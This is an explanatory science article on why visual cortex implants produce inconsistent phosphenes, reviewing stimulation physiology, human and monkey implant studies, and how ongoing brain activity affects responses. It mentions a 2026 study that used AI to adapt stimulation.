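# Why visual cortex implants produce inconsistent phosphenes, and how a 2026 study used AI to adapt the stimulation

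## How electrical stimulation of the visual cortex produces phosphenes

A visual cortical prosthesis is an implant that passes small electric currents into the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes. The currents make a blind person see phosphenes, spots or shapes of light that appear without light entering the eye. Usually, a camera films the scene, a processor turns the picture into stimulation commands, and electrodes in or on the cortex deliver the currents.

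In 1755 Le Roy applied shocks to the head of a blind patient to try to cure the blindness. The treatment failed, but the patient saw vivid phosphenes (Moleirinho, Whalen and colleagues, 2021, *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision*). Brindley and Lewin implanted the first visual prosthesis in the late 1960s, placing 80 electrodes on the right visual cortex of a 52-year-old woman blind from glaucoma. She saw phosphenes from 32 of them.

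Cortical implants are still experimental. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced the third recipient of one such implant, the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis. The recipient now has 544 electrodes. According to Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, the developers compare the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. The implant does not replace a cane or a guide dog.

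### Why the light appears where it does

In normal sight, the retina turns light into neural signals. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, send these signals down the optic nerve to a relay in the thalamus, which passes them to the primary visual cortex, or V1. A retinal implant can help only if the ganglion cells and optic nerve still work. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, cite retinal detachment and congenital glaucoma as diseases that can permanently destroy both. A cortical implant bypasses the retina and optic nerve. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) concludes that it may suit most forms of acquired blindness, except those caused by injury to the cortex itself.

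The visual cortex can stay usable for years without visual input. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) implanted electrodes in a 57-year-old woman who had had no light perception for 16 years. They could still record from her visual neurons, and stimulation produced phosphenes.

Each neuron in V1 responds to light in one small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons have neighbouring receptive fields, so V1 forms a map of the visual field, called the retinotopic map. Each hemisphere maps the opposite side of the visual field. Inouye, and independently Holmes and Lister, discovered the map by comparing the paths of bullets through wounded soldiers' skulls with the gaps in the soldiers' sight. *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons do not Scale* summarises this history.

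The centre of gaze takes up a disproportionately large part of the map. Fine and Boynton describe the map with the formula *w* = log(*z* + *a*), where the complex number *z* is a position in the visual field, *w* is the matching position on the flattened cortex and *a* is half a degree. By this formula, one degree of the visual field covers about eight times the length of cortex at 2 degrees from the centre of gaze that it does at 20 degrees.

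An electric current makes the neurons around the electrode fire. These neurons normally fire when light falls in their receptive fields, so the person sees light there. Fine and Boynton calculate the phosphene as the sum of the receptive fields of all the stimulated cells, each weighted by how strongly the current drives that cell.

Two observations reported in *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) support the account: phosphenes appear where the retinotopic map predicts, and they move when the person moves their eyes. Their position is therefore fixed relative to the gaze rather than the room. Fernández and colleagues studied a woman whose implant was in the right hemisphere, near the part of the map that serves central vision. All her phosphenes appeared just to the left of centre.

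The distortion of the map also affects the size of phosphenes. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization* (van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, 2024) estimates the diameter of the activated patch of cortex as *D* = 2√(*I*/*K*), where *I* is the current and *K* describes how excitable the tissue is. Dividing *D* by the millimetres of cortex per degree of the visual field gives the width of the phosphene. If *K* is 675 microamperes per square millimetre, the value Fine and Boynton use, 50 microamperes would activate a patch roughly half a millimetre across. The phosphene would be about 0.14 degrees wide near the centre of gaze, where a degree takes up about 4 mm of cortex, but more than one degree wide far out, where a degree takes up half a millimetre. These figures are rough, but the same current cannot be expected to produce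 spots of the same size across the visual field.

### The Utah array and the pulse train

Microstimulation passes currents of microamperes through fine electrodes inside the brain. Much of the evidence on it comes from the Utah array, a square grid of about 100 needles. Fernández and colleagues used a version with 10 rows of 10 needles, each 1.5 mm long and 0.4 mm from its neighbours, of which 96 work as electrodes. The same needles can also record from nearby neurons, but the stimulation pulses contaminate the recording, so researchers have to clean it up afterwards. One array covers little of the visual field. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025), John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital compares the result to blurry vision through a small tube.

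Stimulation usually comes as a short train of pulses. Each pulse has two phases, one negative and one positive, that carry equal charge, so that no net charge builds up in the tissue. The experimenter chooses the electrodes and four main settings:

- the current, in microamperes
- the pulse width, meaning the duration of each phase
- the frequency, meaning the number of pulses per second
- the duration of the whole train

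Fernández and colleagues looked for the combination of pulse settings that gave reliable phosphenes with the least current. They chose 50 pulses at 300 per second, a train lasting 166 milliseconds. Each pulse had two phases of 170 microseconds, separated by a gap of 60 microseconds. Chen, Wang and colleagues used the same train in *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* (2023), so the human and animal results are easier to compare.

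Current and pulse width determine the charge in each phase. The woman needed an average of 66.8 microamperes to see a phosphene, which delivers about 11 nanocoulombs in a 170-microsecond phase. With phases of 400 or 800 microseconds, she needed significantly more charge to see one.

Electrodes that rest on the surface of the brain need far more current than electrodes that penetrate it. Cicmil and Krug put the usual range for surface stimulation of V1 at 1 to 5 milliamperes, and they estimate that penetrating electrodes need 10 to 100 times less. Large currents are a safety concern because they can provoke seizures. Surface electrodes also give lower resolution, because each one affects a relatively large volume of cortex and their phosphenes tend to merge when several fire together.

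### Threshold and the psychometric curve

The probability that a person reports a phosphene rises gradually with the current, and a graph of this relationship is called a psychometric curve. A very weak pulse train almost never produces a phosphene, and a strong one nearly always does. At currents in between, the same train produces a phosphene on some trials but not on others. The threshold is the current at which the person reports a phosphene on half of the trials.

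Chen and colleagues measured thresholds in two sighted monkeys, which signalled a phosphene by looking towards it. Half of the trials were catch trials without stimulation, on which the animal earned its reward by keeping its gaze still. After 10 to 20 stimulated trials the researchers fitted a standard S-shaped curve, the Weibull function, and read the threshold from it. The function can be written as

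*P*(*I*) = 1 − 2^(−(*I*/*T*)^*β*)

where *P* is the probability of a report, *I* the current, *T* the threshold and *β* the steepness. When *I* equals *T*, the probability is one half. With *β* at 3, half the threshold current would succeed on about 8 percent of trials and twice the threshold current on more than 99 percent.

If an electrode always behaved the same way, its curve would be a vertical step. The slope therefore indicates variation but does not show the cause. An electrode with a threshold of 60 microamperes will, by definition, fail to produce a phosphene half the time at that current.

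### Electrodes as pixels

Designers of visual prostheses have generally assumed that each electrode produces one phosphene in a fairly fixed place, and that many phosphenes together form a picture. Moleirinho and colleagues state this assumption and call phosphenes "the pixels of artificial vision". In its simplest form, the "scoreboard model", every electrode produces a round dot of the same size, like the lights on a sports scoreboard. Fine and Boynton consider this model misleading, and the distortion of the retinotopic map is one reason to agree with them.

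Problems also arise when two or more electrodes are active at once. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs of electrodes, and in 76 percent of the stimulations the woman saw one larger phosphene instead of two. Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, found that stimulating several surface electrodes in a static pattern did not produce letters, but tracing the letter across the cortex did. The pixel idea still has some support, because the woman with the Utah array learned to identify some letters from electrodes that were active together.

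The assumption leads naturally to open-loop stimulation, which fixes the settings in advance without using recorded brain activity to choose them. If electrode 28 always gives the same spot at the same current, the processor needs only a table of electrodes, places and currents. Experimenters do adjust that table when the person describes what they see. *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes work of this kind with Utah arrays in three blind volunteers and classes it as having no closed-loop feedback.

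Closed-loop stimulation uses recorded brain activity to choose or change the settings. The recording may capture the evoked response, which is the neural activity that follows a train and that researchers attribute to it. It may also capture ongoing activity, which was already present when the train arrived. This activity appears partly as spikes, the brief discharges of neurons close to the needle, and partly in the local field potential (LFP), a slower voltage signal that sums the activity of many nearby cells. In this context, researchers use "brain state" to mean a summary of the ongoing activity just before stimulation. UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes the study published in *Neuron* in August 2026 as using deep learning to adapt stimulation to a blind participant's cortical responses, which makes it a closed-loop study.

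### Four kinds of variation

The claim that the same stimulation gives different results can mean several things, and only one of them is a reason to measure brain activity just before every train of pulses.

The size of V1 varies from person to person. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* reports that, in 29 people, the part of V1 that serves the central 8 degrees of vision ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere. An array of fixed size therefore covers a larger share of the visual field in some people than in others, and researchers can't simply reuse one patient's table of phosphene positions for another.

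Electrodes within a single array also differ. In the woman Fernández and colleagues studied, thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 microamperes, and 8 of the 96 electrodes produced no reliable phosphene.

The effects of stimulation also change slowly, over days or months. In the woman studied by Fernández and colleagues, the average threshold rose from 64.8 to 80.4 microamperes in the last four months of the study. They report this as a 19.4 percent rise, although it is 24 percent when measured from the starting value, and call the thresholds relatively stable. Chen and colleagues saw much larger changes in one monkey. Over about 20 months, the average threshold of the electrodes that still worked at the end rose from 19 to 80 microamperes, and the share of tested electrodes that produced phosphenes fell from 98 to 24 percent. When the researchers later examined the brains of both animals, they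 found new tissue around the arrays and damage to the cortex beneath. Measuring brain state a fraction of a second before each train would not repair such damage, which calls for better implants or recalibration.

The variation that matters most here occurs from one moment to the next while the person, electrode, settings and condition of the implant stay the same. In an example from Fernández and colleagues, ten identical trains produced only four phosphenes. The central question is whether ongoing activity explains such differences, and the other kinds of variation can easily be mistaken for an answer.

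If one electrode has a threshold of 20 microamperes and another has a threshold of 100, and both are perfectly consistent, a current of 60 microamperes will always produce a phosphene at the first electrode and never at the second. An experimenter who pooled the trials from both would find phosphenes half the time and might conclude that the cortex was unpredictable. Pooling sessions from different months can mislead in the same way. When each threshold is estimated from only 10 or 20 trials, the measured difference between two electrodes may also be partly due to chance, even if their thresholds really do differ.

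Phosphenes can also change within a session. They move with the person's gaze, which many blind people cannot hold steady. Many also see phosphenes without stimulation. *Large scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* mentions both problems. Fernández and colleagues recorded about one spontaneous phosphene every 5 to 10 seconds in the first days after surgery. They therefore mixed in sham trials, with the usual warning tone but no current, and after training the woman reported a phosphene on only 23 of 500. Prolonged or repeated stimulation can also leave the cortex less excitable for a while, which van der Grinten and colleagues account for with a "memory trace" in their simulator.

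A convincing test of the brain-state explanation therefore has to deliver many identical trains through the same electrode within a short period, include sham trials among them, and leave enough time between trains for the cortex to recover. It also has to record brain activity before each train. Even if that activity correlated with the person's reports, there would still be some doubt about whether the phosphene itself had changed or only the person's readiness to report a faint one.

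## What implanted people reported when the settings stayed the same

Most researchers who placed electrodes on or in the human visual cortex between 1968 and 2021 wanted to know whether stimulation could restore useful sight. Few of them planned to repeat the same pulse train many times and count how often it failed. Most of their published evidence on consistency comes from experiments with other aims, and much of it describes phosphenes that were fairly reliable.

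### Early reports, 1968 to 1996

Brindley and Lewin (1968) reported in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* that a single surface electrode usually gave their patient one very small white spot at a constant position in the left half of her visual field. Some electrodes produced several spots or a small cloud instead. She could easily distinguish the phosphenes produced by electrodes 2.4 mm apart. When several electrodes were active together, she saw simple patterns that the researchers could predict.

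Stronger stimulation produced extra phosphenes, roughly mirrored about the horizontal midline of the visual field. One possible reason, which Cicmil and Krug mention, is that a high current spreads to a neighbouring part of the cortex. Phosphenes normally stopped when the current did, but after strong stimulation they sometimes lasted for up to two minutes. A second pulse train delivered while they lasted would not be a true repeat of the first, even with identical settings.

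*Phosphenes produced by electrical stimulation of human occipital cortex* (Dobelle and Mladejovsky, 1974) reports on conscious volunteers who were having surgery on the occipital lobe for other reasons. Changing the electrodes or the pulse settings had little effect on what the volunteers saw, although it did change the thresholds. Presumably, then, phosphenes also look much the same when the settings stay the same. But an operation is a poor setting for many repeated trials. Clinical demands limit the time available with patients and often rule out fully controlled experiments (Cicmil and Krug).

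In 1996 Schmidt and colleagues published results from penetrating microelectrodes in a blind volunteer. According to Fernández and colleagues, currents in the tens of microamperes were enough to produce phosphenes, and two electrodes half a millimetre apart produced separate ones, though the phosphenes varied somewhat in where they appeared. Schmidt's group had implanted the electrodes one by one, and many broke early, which cut the testing short. Cicmil and Krug nonetheless cite the study as evidence that thresholds can be stable below 50 microamperes.

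According to Cicmil and Krug's table of methods, none of these three groups recorded neural activity, so nobody could have compared any variation the volunteers noticed with the state of the cortex at the time.

### Ten repeats on the surface of the cortex

In one of the clearest tests of repeating the same stimulation, Beauchamp and colleagues used two surface electrodes in a blind participant. They first found a current that produced a phosphene from each electrode (3.6 and 4 milliamperes). They then delivered trains of six pulses over 100 milliseconds, ten times per setting, and the participant marked on a touchscreen where each phosphene appeared.

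Phosphenes from the first electrode appeared on average 13.3 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, and the reported positions fell within an ellipse of 1.0 by 0.5 degrees. The second electrode produced phosphenes 5.4 degrees to the right, within an ellipse of 0.9 by 0.6 degrees. The researchers also tried current steering, dividing the current between two electrodes to stimulate a point between them. Three different divisions gave three more clusters at intermediate positions, none wider than half a degree. The five clusters did not overlap.

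So the phosphene's position was consistent in this participant, at least for currents the researchers had chosen because they produced phosphenes. The experiment was not designed to measure how often a weaker train would fail to produce one.

The researchers also repeated whole letters, which they traced by stimulating electrodes in sequence. Two blind participants drew what they saw after each sequence, and a computer grouped the drawings by similarity. It put 23 of 28 drawings in the right group for one participant and 36 of 40 for the other. The second participant also named 37 of 40 patterns correctly. This is good evidence that a useful percept can be repeated, but weaker evidence about single phosphenes, because a person can still recognise a letter such as N if one part of it is faint.

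When the same group stimulated five electrodes at once in a sighted participant, they expected five phosphenes, but the participant saw two large ones. A different set of five electrodes also produced two. Phosphenes might merge in the same way every time, so merging alone doesn't show that the same settings produce inconsistent results.

### Six months with a Utah array

In the volunteer whom Fernández and colleagues studied, 88 of the 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, with a mean threshold of 66.8 ± 36.5 microamperes. The 36.5 is the standard deviation across electrodes, so it measures how much thresholds differed between electrodes, not how much any one electrode's threshold varied.

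Stimulating with pairs of electrodes made little difference to the threshold, but groups of four neighbouring electrodes lowered it to a mean of 48.0 ± 22.6 microamperes, 28 percent below the single-electrode value. Each electrode in the group carried the same current, so the total was higher than for one electrode alone. The researchers describe the four-electrode thresholds as very stable over time. They also used groups of four when choosing the pulse settings, which they said was to reduce the variability of the responses. Groups probably work better because they drive more neurons, so it matters less if a few fail to respond.

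The largest test of detection used trains above threshold. Over four days the woman received 1,000 of them through various electrodes, mixed with the 500 sham trials, and she reported 947. She missed about one train in 19, which is a low rate overall, although a few electrodes could still have performed poorly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers delivered 30 stimulation trains above threshold in succession, and the brightness and size of the phosphenes did not change significantly. The correlation they used to test this was 0.010. A correlation this close to zero rules out steady fading, but phosphenes that varied randomly between bright and dim over the 30 trials would produce the same result.

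The woman mapped the phosphenes by pointing to the position of each one on a tablet with a small post at its centre, in 18 sessions over the six months. One figure from Fernández and colleagues plots the phosphenes from the same four electrodes in five trials, and their positions shift visibly between trials. The researchers reported that the shifts were always below half a degree and depended partly on where her eyes were pointing.

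Near the centre of gaze, one degree of the visual field takes up roughly 4 mm of cortex, so an error of half a degree corresponds to about 2 mm, or five times the distance between neighbouring needles. An error of that size would matter little for finding a doorway, but it would make it hard to tell from the reported position alone which of several nearby electrodes had been active.

In *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, a 2021 commentary on the study, Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues focused more on how disordered the phosphenes were. When the experimenters stimulated the electrodes in one column in turn, the phosphenes did not form an orderly line. Groups of electrodes sometimes produced the expected letter and sometimes an unrelated shape or nothing recognisable. The commentary suggests several reasons, including current that excites nerve fibres passing through from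 elsewhere, and inaccurate reports by the patient.

Most of this disorder is a spatial mismatch between what the map predicts and what the person sees. Careful calibration could correct it if each electrode always gave the same result. Only one observation in the commentary concerns change over time. When one electrode was stimulated repeatedly, little neural activity and no phosphene followed at first, but more activity and a phosphene followed later. This observation is the commentary's basis for proposing closed-loop stimulation.

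### Too few repeats near threshold

These studies contain runs of 5 to 30 exact repeats, mostly at currents strong enough to produce a phosphene nearly every time. Animal experiments only partly fill this gap. In monkeys, Chen and colleagues adjusted the current from trial to trial to find the threshold, so the 10 to 20 stimulated trials per electrode include only a few at any one current.

Such short runs cannot reveal a moderate effect of brain state. Suppose an electrode at threshold produces a phosphene on 60 percent of trials in one brain state and 40 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, an experimenter would need about 95 trials in each state, or 190 in all. The effect is even harder to detect at high currents, because the electrode rarely fails.

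This also helps to reconcile reports of reliable and unreliable phosphenes. Cicmil and Krug conclude that stimulating early visual cortex reliably produces simple phosphenes, and Chen and colleagues write that the phosphenes' positions are consistent across sessions. Both statements can be true of strong trains while weak trains through the same electrodes fail half the time. Using more current may be the sensible choice for many purposes, but it passes more charge into the tissue. It also made the phosphenes brighter in the woman with the Utah array, so a device that always stimulates strongly gives up some control over brightness.

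Philip Troyk, who leads work on the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis at the Illinois Institute of Technology, says in Freethink's *Brain implant for "artificial vision" is still working after 2 years* that his team was pleasantly surprised by its stability. This is encouraging evidence about how long an implant can last in a person, though a device can work for years and still occasionally fail to produce a phosphene when it delivers a pulse train.

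### Drawings from retinal implants

Some of the best data on repeated phosphenes come from retinal implants rather than cortical ones. In *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts*, Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues (2019) worked with four people who had lost their sight to retinitis pigmentosa and had Argus retinal implants. The researchers stimulated single electrodes in random order, five times each with a fixed duration, and collected 400 drawings of the phosphenes from the participants.

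Some electrodes produced nearly the same shape all five times, while others produced shapes that varied in size and form. To judge whether the electrodes were consistent overall, the researchers measured the area, orientation and elongation of every drawing. They then compared the variation among the five drawings from one electrode with the variation among drawings picked at random from all of that person's electrodes.

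In all four people, phosphenes from the same electrode varied less in orientation than phosphenes from different electrodes. They also varied less in area in three people, with a borderline result in the fourth, and less in elongation in two. In the other two, nearly all the phosphenes were long and thin, so there was little variation in elongation to compare. Many of the differences between electrodes arose because the current excited nerve fibres running past the electrode, which stretched the phosphenes along the path of those fibres.

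People who have been blind for years may also draw inaccurately. To test this, the researchers asked the participants to feel shapes cut from felt and draw them. The errors were similar to those in the phosphene drawings, so inaccurate drawing may explain a good part of the apparent variation.

These results do not transfer directly to cortical implants, but they are relevant to the role of ongoing brain activity because signals from a retinal implant still pass through the visual cortex. The trials came in random order, so if a general change such as drowsiness had caused most of the variation, it should have affected all the electrodes to a similar degree. Instead, some electrodes were consistent and others were not, which suggests a more local cause, perhaps the contact between the electrode and the retina or a current too close to threshold.

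### Changes over months and years

Chen and colleagues followed two monkeys, each with 1,024 electrodes, for three to three and a half years. Over that time, some electrodes stopped working and the quality of the recorded signals declined. Thresholds rose in only one of the animals.

Impedance, the resistance that an electrode and the surrounding tissue offer to an alternating current, fell over the same period. Engineers often use it as a quick check on an electrode's condition, but it can be hard to interpret. On one array that the researchers examined under an electron microscope, the metal oxide coating had degraded, and electrodes with broken tips had higher impedances. The animals also became worse at spotting small dots of light in the part of the visual field served by the implanted cortex, so the damage affected normal sight as well as phosphenes.

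*Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation* (Fernández, Alfaro and González-López, 2020) explains how the tissue reacts. The needles tear small blood vessels as they enter, and blood cells and proteins stick to them. Immune cells then surround the needles, and some fuse into giant cells that form a barrier. If the inflammation persists, a dense sheath can develop between the electrode and the neurons it is supposed to stimulate, so more current is needed to reach them.

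The brain also moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, while the implant stays still. The three authors discuss this movement as a source of damage. In principle, it could also change the distance between a needle and the nearest neurons from one train to the next, causing rapid variation unrelated to neural activity.

The woman with the Utah array had fewer problems than the monkeys. Impedance rose during the first 15 days and then returned to its starting level, and the quality of the recordings did not change significantly. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a later analysis of her recordings, in which low-frequency signals were stable but high-frequency power and the synchrony between electrodes gradually declined. The review treats this pattern as a sign that her cortex was adapting, not that the device was failing.

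When thresholds drift, whatever the reason, someone has to measure them again. Chen and colleagues did so in an average of 10.5 sessions per electrode in one monkey and 4.5 in the other. By a rough calculation, with 15 stimulated trials and 15 catch trials per electrode, at three seconds a trial, one round of measurements on 1,024 electrodes would take more than 25 hours. A patient could not do that every month. The 2020 review also concludes that fitting hundreds of electrodes one by one is impractical, and suggests that an implant could use the neural responses it records, or machine learning, to find its own settings. This would be a reason to record brain activity even if ongoing activity had no effect on phosphenes.

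### Eye movements and spontaneous phosphenes

Gaze is the most obvious cause of shifting phosphenes, because phosphenes move with the eyes. The one exception Brindley and Lewin found was that phosphenes stayed fixed in space during the vestibular reflex, which turns the eyes to keep the gaze steady when the head moves. An unnoticed one-degree drift in gaze would move a phosphene by one degree, which is enough to produce all the scatter in the human mapping experiments described above.

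Many studies did not record eye movements, which Cicmil and Krug regard as a gap in the evidence. In their 2021 commentary, Beauchamp and colleagues recommend measuring eye position at the moment of stimulation. They also recommend having the person start each trial by placing both hands on a point they can feel, and then report where phosphenes lie relative to one another. Maps made this way vary less and agree better with the known layout of the visual cortex.

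Eye movements can explain a phosphene in the wrong place. They are a much less convincing explanation for a phosphene that fails to appear.

Spontaneous phosphenes have the opposite effect, because they can make a failed train look like a success. Just after surgery, the woman with the Utah array reported one every 5 to 10 seconds. If they occurred at random and she had one second to respond, between 10 and 18 percent of trials would have included one by chance. Six weeks later, she reported one every 30 to 60 seconds, which would have lowered the figure to about 2 to 3 percent. After 12 weeks she saw them only occasionally. Without sham trials, a researcher comparing early sessions with late ones might conclude that the cortex had become harder to excite, when only the false successes had become rarer.

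She also needed two months of almost daily sessions with Fernández and colleagues before she could reliably tell spontaneous phosphenes from electrical ones, because the two looked very alike. She learned to recognize the electrical ones as small spots that followed the warning tone and always appeared in the same region.

*Large scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* (2026) introduces NEUmap, a mapping method that avoids some of these problems by requiring fewer reports from the person. It starts from the activity that electrodes record at rest. Activity is more similar at neighbouring electrodes than at distant ones, so an algorithm can work out the electrodes' relative positions. The person then reports the phosphenes from a few electrodes, called anchor points, and the software uses those reports to place the whole map in the visual field. In three blind volunteers,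 NEUmap mapped 73 to 91 of the 96 electrodes.

NEUmap's first step needs less than a second of resting activity. Eye movements and spontaneous phosphenes can't distort this step the way they distort a person's reports, but they can still cause errors in the anchor points, and one such error could shift the estimated positions of many phosphenes. NEUmap also estimates only where a phosphene should appear, so it can't help when a pulse train sometimes produces none.

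### What counts as a "yes"

Whether someone reports a faint light depends on their judgement as well as their vision. A cautious person reports a light only when they are sure, while a less cautious one reports any flicker. The same person may also become more or less cautious during a session.

A change in how readily a person says yes can have a large effect on how often she reports a phosphene. In the standard model of such decisions, a person says yes when an internal signal exceeds a cut-off, and random noise in the signal follows a bell curve. The woman with the Utah array said yes on 4.6 percent of sham trials. Suppose that with this cut-off she detects a certain weak train half the time. If she lowered the cut-off until she said yes on 15 percent of sham trials, she would report the same train about 74 percent of the time, with no change in the phosphene or the response of the cortex.

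At currents below 5 microamperes, far less than most of her thresholds, she often noticed a very dim light that she called a "change of intensity". She could not easily say where it was or how large. Whether to count it as a phosphene was a matter of judgement. If she became stricter about this, that could have contributed to the rise in her thresholds over the last four months, alongside any change in the tissue.

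Sham trials help researchers detect changes in how readily a person says yes. A forced-choice test is better because a general tendency to say yes doesn't affect the result. The person hears two tones, only one of which comes with current, and has to say which one brought the phosphene. The woman chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time in such a test, so she clearly perceived the stronger trains. To study inconsistency, researchers would have to repeat the test many times with weak trains.

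Her answers also became more accurate with practice, although the stimulation patterns stayed the same. In a forced choice between two patterns that produced a horizontal and a vertical line, she was right 81.4 percent of the time overall and reached 100 percent in later sessions. With a small "o" and a capital "O", she reached 90 to 95 percent after 70 trials and 100 percent by the end of 400. A simple explanation is that she learned to interpret what she saw, in which case some of the early inconsistency came from interpretation. Her cortex may instead have become steadier, but that explanation is less simple.

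People tire over hundreds of trials, and lapses of attention could explain some of the 53 strong trains that the woman missed. But a lapse of attention is also a change in brain activity, so it is not clearly an alternative to the brain-state explanation. It might weaken the visual cortex's response to the current, or it might leave that response intact and make the person slower to notice or report the light. Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities from button presses alone.

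### A participant who regained some sight

*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who lost his sight when the blood supply to both optic nerves failed. After more than three years without light perception, he received a Utah array in the same clinical trial as the woman.

Two days after the operation, while the researchers were measuring his first thresholds, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. They thought these might be spontaneous phosphenes and tried to reassure him. He insisted, so one of them moved their arms into different positions, and he described each one correctly. Within a month he had the highest possible scores on tests of light, location and motion. By six months his visual acuity with both eyes was 23 times the baseline, and he could read large letters. Eighteen months after surgeons removed the implant,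 his acuity was still 11 times better than before the operation.

The cause is uncertain. The title of the paper links the recovery to stimulation, but the man noticed it just two days after surgery, when stimulation had barely begun. Some of the pathway from the eye had also survived, since his left pupil reacted very slightly to light before the operation. With one patient, researchers can't separate the effects of the current from those of the surgery or of a natural recovery.

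Such a recovery complicates a phosphene experiment in two ways. A participant who can see a little may mistake a passing shadow or a reflection for a phosphene. Researchers can prevent this by darkening the room or covering his eyes, but they have no reason to do so if they believe he is completely blind. Signals from his eyes also now reach his visual cortex and add to the activity already present when each train arrives, which is harder to correct for. A change in his thresholds over the following months could come from the implant, his returning sight or both.

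## How ongoing brain activity changes the response to a fixed pulse

Neurons in the visual cortex keep exciting and inhibiting one another even when no light reaches the eye, so a pulse of current always acts on a network that is already active. Physiologists can explain fairly well why this activity should change the response to the pulse. They have much less direct evidence from the visual cortex, because most of the relevant animal experiments used light instead of current, or applied current to another part of the brain.

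### What the current excites first

A neuron receives signals on its branches and cell body. When the voltage across its membrane passes a certain level, the neuron fires a spike. The spike travels down a long fibre called the axon to junctions called synapses, where it excites or inhibits other cells.

A small current near an electrode mostly triggers spikes in axons, not in cell bodies. Experiments by several groups, including Histed and colleagues in 2009, supported this account. An axon that passes close to the electrode may belong to a distant cell and may end several millimetres away. In the motor cortex of awake monkeys, single pulses through one electrode of a Utah array made neurons up to 4.5 mm away fire, though nearby neurons responded more often and sooner. The round patch of activated tissue in the phosphene formulas is therefore a simplification. Van der Grinten and colleagues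 cite an estimate that one electrode activates between tens and thousands of neurons.

A spike that starts partway along an axon can also travel backwards to its own cell body. If that cell has just fired spontaneously, the two spikes meet and cancel out. In the monkeys, neurons still responded to pulses that came less than a millisecond after a spontaneous spike, so the pulses probably excited most of them through synapses.

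Brain state probably has most of its effect at this second step. A strong enough current will usually trigger a spike in a nearby axon, but whether the next cell also fires depends on what other input it is receiving at the time.

### How close a cell is to firing

At rest, the inside of a typical cortical neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, and the neuron fires when this difference falls to roughly 50 millivolts. If a pulse reduces the difference by 10 millivolts, a cell that other inputs have already brought to 58 will fire, but a cell at 65 will not.

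This all-or-nothing step can turn small differences in input into larger differences in output. *Spontaneous Infraslow Fluctuations Modulate Hippocampal EPSP-PS Coupling* reports a clear example from the rat hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. The experimenters stimulated a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus in ten rats, using pulses of constant intensity every four seconds for 28 minutes. The strength of the synaptic input varied with a standard deviation of about 12 percent of its mean, while the population spike, which reflects how many cells fire together, varied by 38 percent. In seven rats that received a pulse every ten seconds, the figures were 15 and 22 percent. The hippocampus is wired differently from the visual cortex, but in both, fibres excite cells through synapses.

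In 16 of 18 neurons in monkey motor cortex, the chance of a response also depended on how long ago the neuron had last fired, rising and falling with the neuron's firing rhythm. The other two responded to so many of the pulses that the current may have been too strong for timing to matter.

The overall level of activity is a poor guide to how a particular neuron will respond. In the monkeys, a higher spontaneous firing rate was associated with more evoked spikes and a shorter inhibition in only 51 percent of 585 recordings. Neurons that became less responsive as their firing rate rose tended to be closer to the stimulated needle.

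### Inhibition and the rest of the train

*Neural mechanisms of the temporal response of cortical neurons to intracortical microstimulation* (Kumaravelu and Grill, 2024) describes the response to a single pulse as remarkably stereotyped. It begins with a brief excitation, which appeared after 1.5 to 10 milliseconds in the monkeys. The neurons then usually fell silent for 5 to 100 milliseconds.

The silence arises because the current excites axons that also lead to inhibitory neurons, which release the chemical GABA onto their neighbours. The excited cells also drive more inhibitory neurons. Butovas and Schwarz, who studied this inhibition in 2003, attributed it to a slow type of GABA receptor, but the shorter silences in the monkeys fit a faster type better. In *Spatiotemporal recruitment of inhibition and excitation in the mammalian cortex*, Dadarlat, Sun and Stryker consider the contribution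 of inhibitory neurons poorly understood.

The response to a pulse can follow the same sequence each time but vary in strength. In the whisker area of rat cortex, the LFP response has an early phase, which matches a volley of spikes, and a later phase of about 100 milliseconds, which matches the silence. When rats moved their whiskers, the early phase stayed the same but the later one became much smaller. Whisker movement thus changed the inhibition more than the initial excitation.

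Phosphene experiments use trains of pulses, usually 50 pulses at 300 per second. A new pulse arrives every 3.3 milliseconds, so nearly every pulse falls within the inhibition that earlier pulses caused. Pulses can still make neurons fire during this period, but each one restarts the inhibition. By the end of the train, much of the activity around the electrode results from the stimulation.

Activity from before the train should therefore most affect the response to the first few pulses. It might determine whether the response builds up or dies away. Alternatively, a 166-millisecond train might include both favourable and unfavourable moments, so the differences partly cancel out. Single-pulse experiments cannot show which happens.

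### Waves in the visual cortex of the cat

The best-known evidence that ongoing activity explains variable responses comes from Arieli, Sterkin and colleagues (1996), in *Dynamics of Ongoing Activity*. They showed moving gratings to six anaesthetised cats whose visual cortex was stained with a dye that changes with membrane voltage. A grid of 144 light detectors recorded a 2 mm square of the cortex every 3.5 milliseconds, and a microelectrode in the same area recorded the LFP and the spikes of two neurons.

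Responses to the same grating varied from trial to trial by at least as much as the size of the average response, even though the dye signal combined the activity of many cells. The researchers then looked at the pattern of activity just before each response began, which they called the initial state. At one site, over 34 trials, the correlation between the initial state and the activity 42 milliseconds later was 0.9, so the initial state accounted for about 81 percent of the variance there (0.9 squared).

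The relationship held across most of the filmed area in all 35 recording sessions. The initial state also correlated significantly with the evoked LFP in 31 sessions and with the firing of a single neuron in 24.

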